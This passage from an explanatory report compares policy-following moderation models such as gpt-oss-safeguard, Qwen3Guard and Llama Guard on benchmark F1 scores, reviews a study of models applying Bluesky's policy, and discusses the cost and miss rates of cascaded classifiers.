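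OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9 for both models on OpenAI's own moderation benchmark, and 79.3 and 79.9 on ToxicChat. Qwen3Guard's loose mode, the better of its two modes on both benchmarks, scored 81.3 on the first and 82.8 on the second. Using a written policy thus gave roughly the same results as the better mode, without the need to find out which mode was better.

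A harder internal test gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every one. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. Their accuracy on each policy may be much higher. A model with a 93% chance of being right on each of ten policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model given a written rule. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that the model will apply the intended threshold. Even with instructions for each of the three rules, GPT-5 averaged 73.3 on FlexBench's questions, more than 8 points below FlexGuard.

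Majumdar and colleagues had several models that read both text and images apply Bluesky's policy. With only a short definition of each label, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. On a random sample of posts, Gemini 3.5 with the full policy had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Bluesky's system rarely flagged harmless posts but caught only 12% of the harmful ones. These figures are rough because the sample contained only 27 harmful posts.

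The models still disagreed about mild abuse. Gemma 4 often labelled a post "rude" when Qwen3.5 labelled it safe. In their explanations, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules that its human moderators use for rudeness, intolerance and threats, so the researchers had taken their detailed rules from the company that automates Bluesky's labels for sexual content, graphic images and self-harm. More precise rules about rudeness might have reduced the disagreement.

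Not every model can follow a new policy. Llama Guard, which Meta trained on a fixed set of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it came from. It still scored lower when given the full policy. Even models designed to read policies may miss more abuse than ones with a built-in definition. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of filters for chatbots, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 71% of hateful answers and Qwen3Guard's strict mode caught 85%, though these rates don't measure how much harmless text each would flag.

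Developers are still working on both approaches. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) presents a guard model that needs no policy in its prompt and compares it with six models that receive one, including gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral.

Running a large model on every post is also expensive on a busy platform. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard examines. If the small classifier lets an insult through, the larger model never checks it against the written policy, so the small classifier's threshold has to be low. With a threshold of 0.005, the classifier in the first example of this section would send 315 of the 1,000 posts to the larger model, including 91 of the 100 forbidden ones. The other nine would stay up however well the larger model applied the policy.
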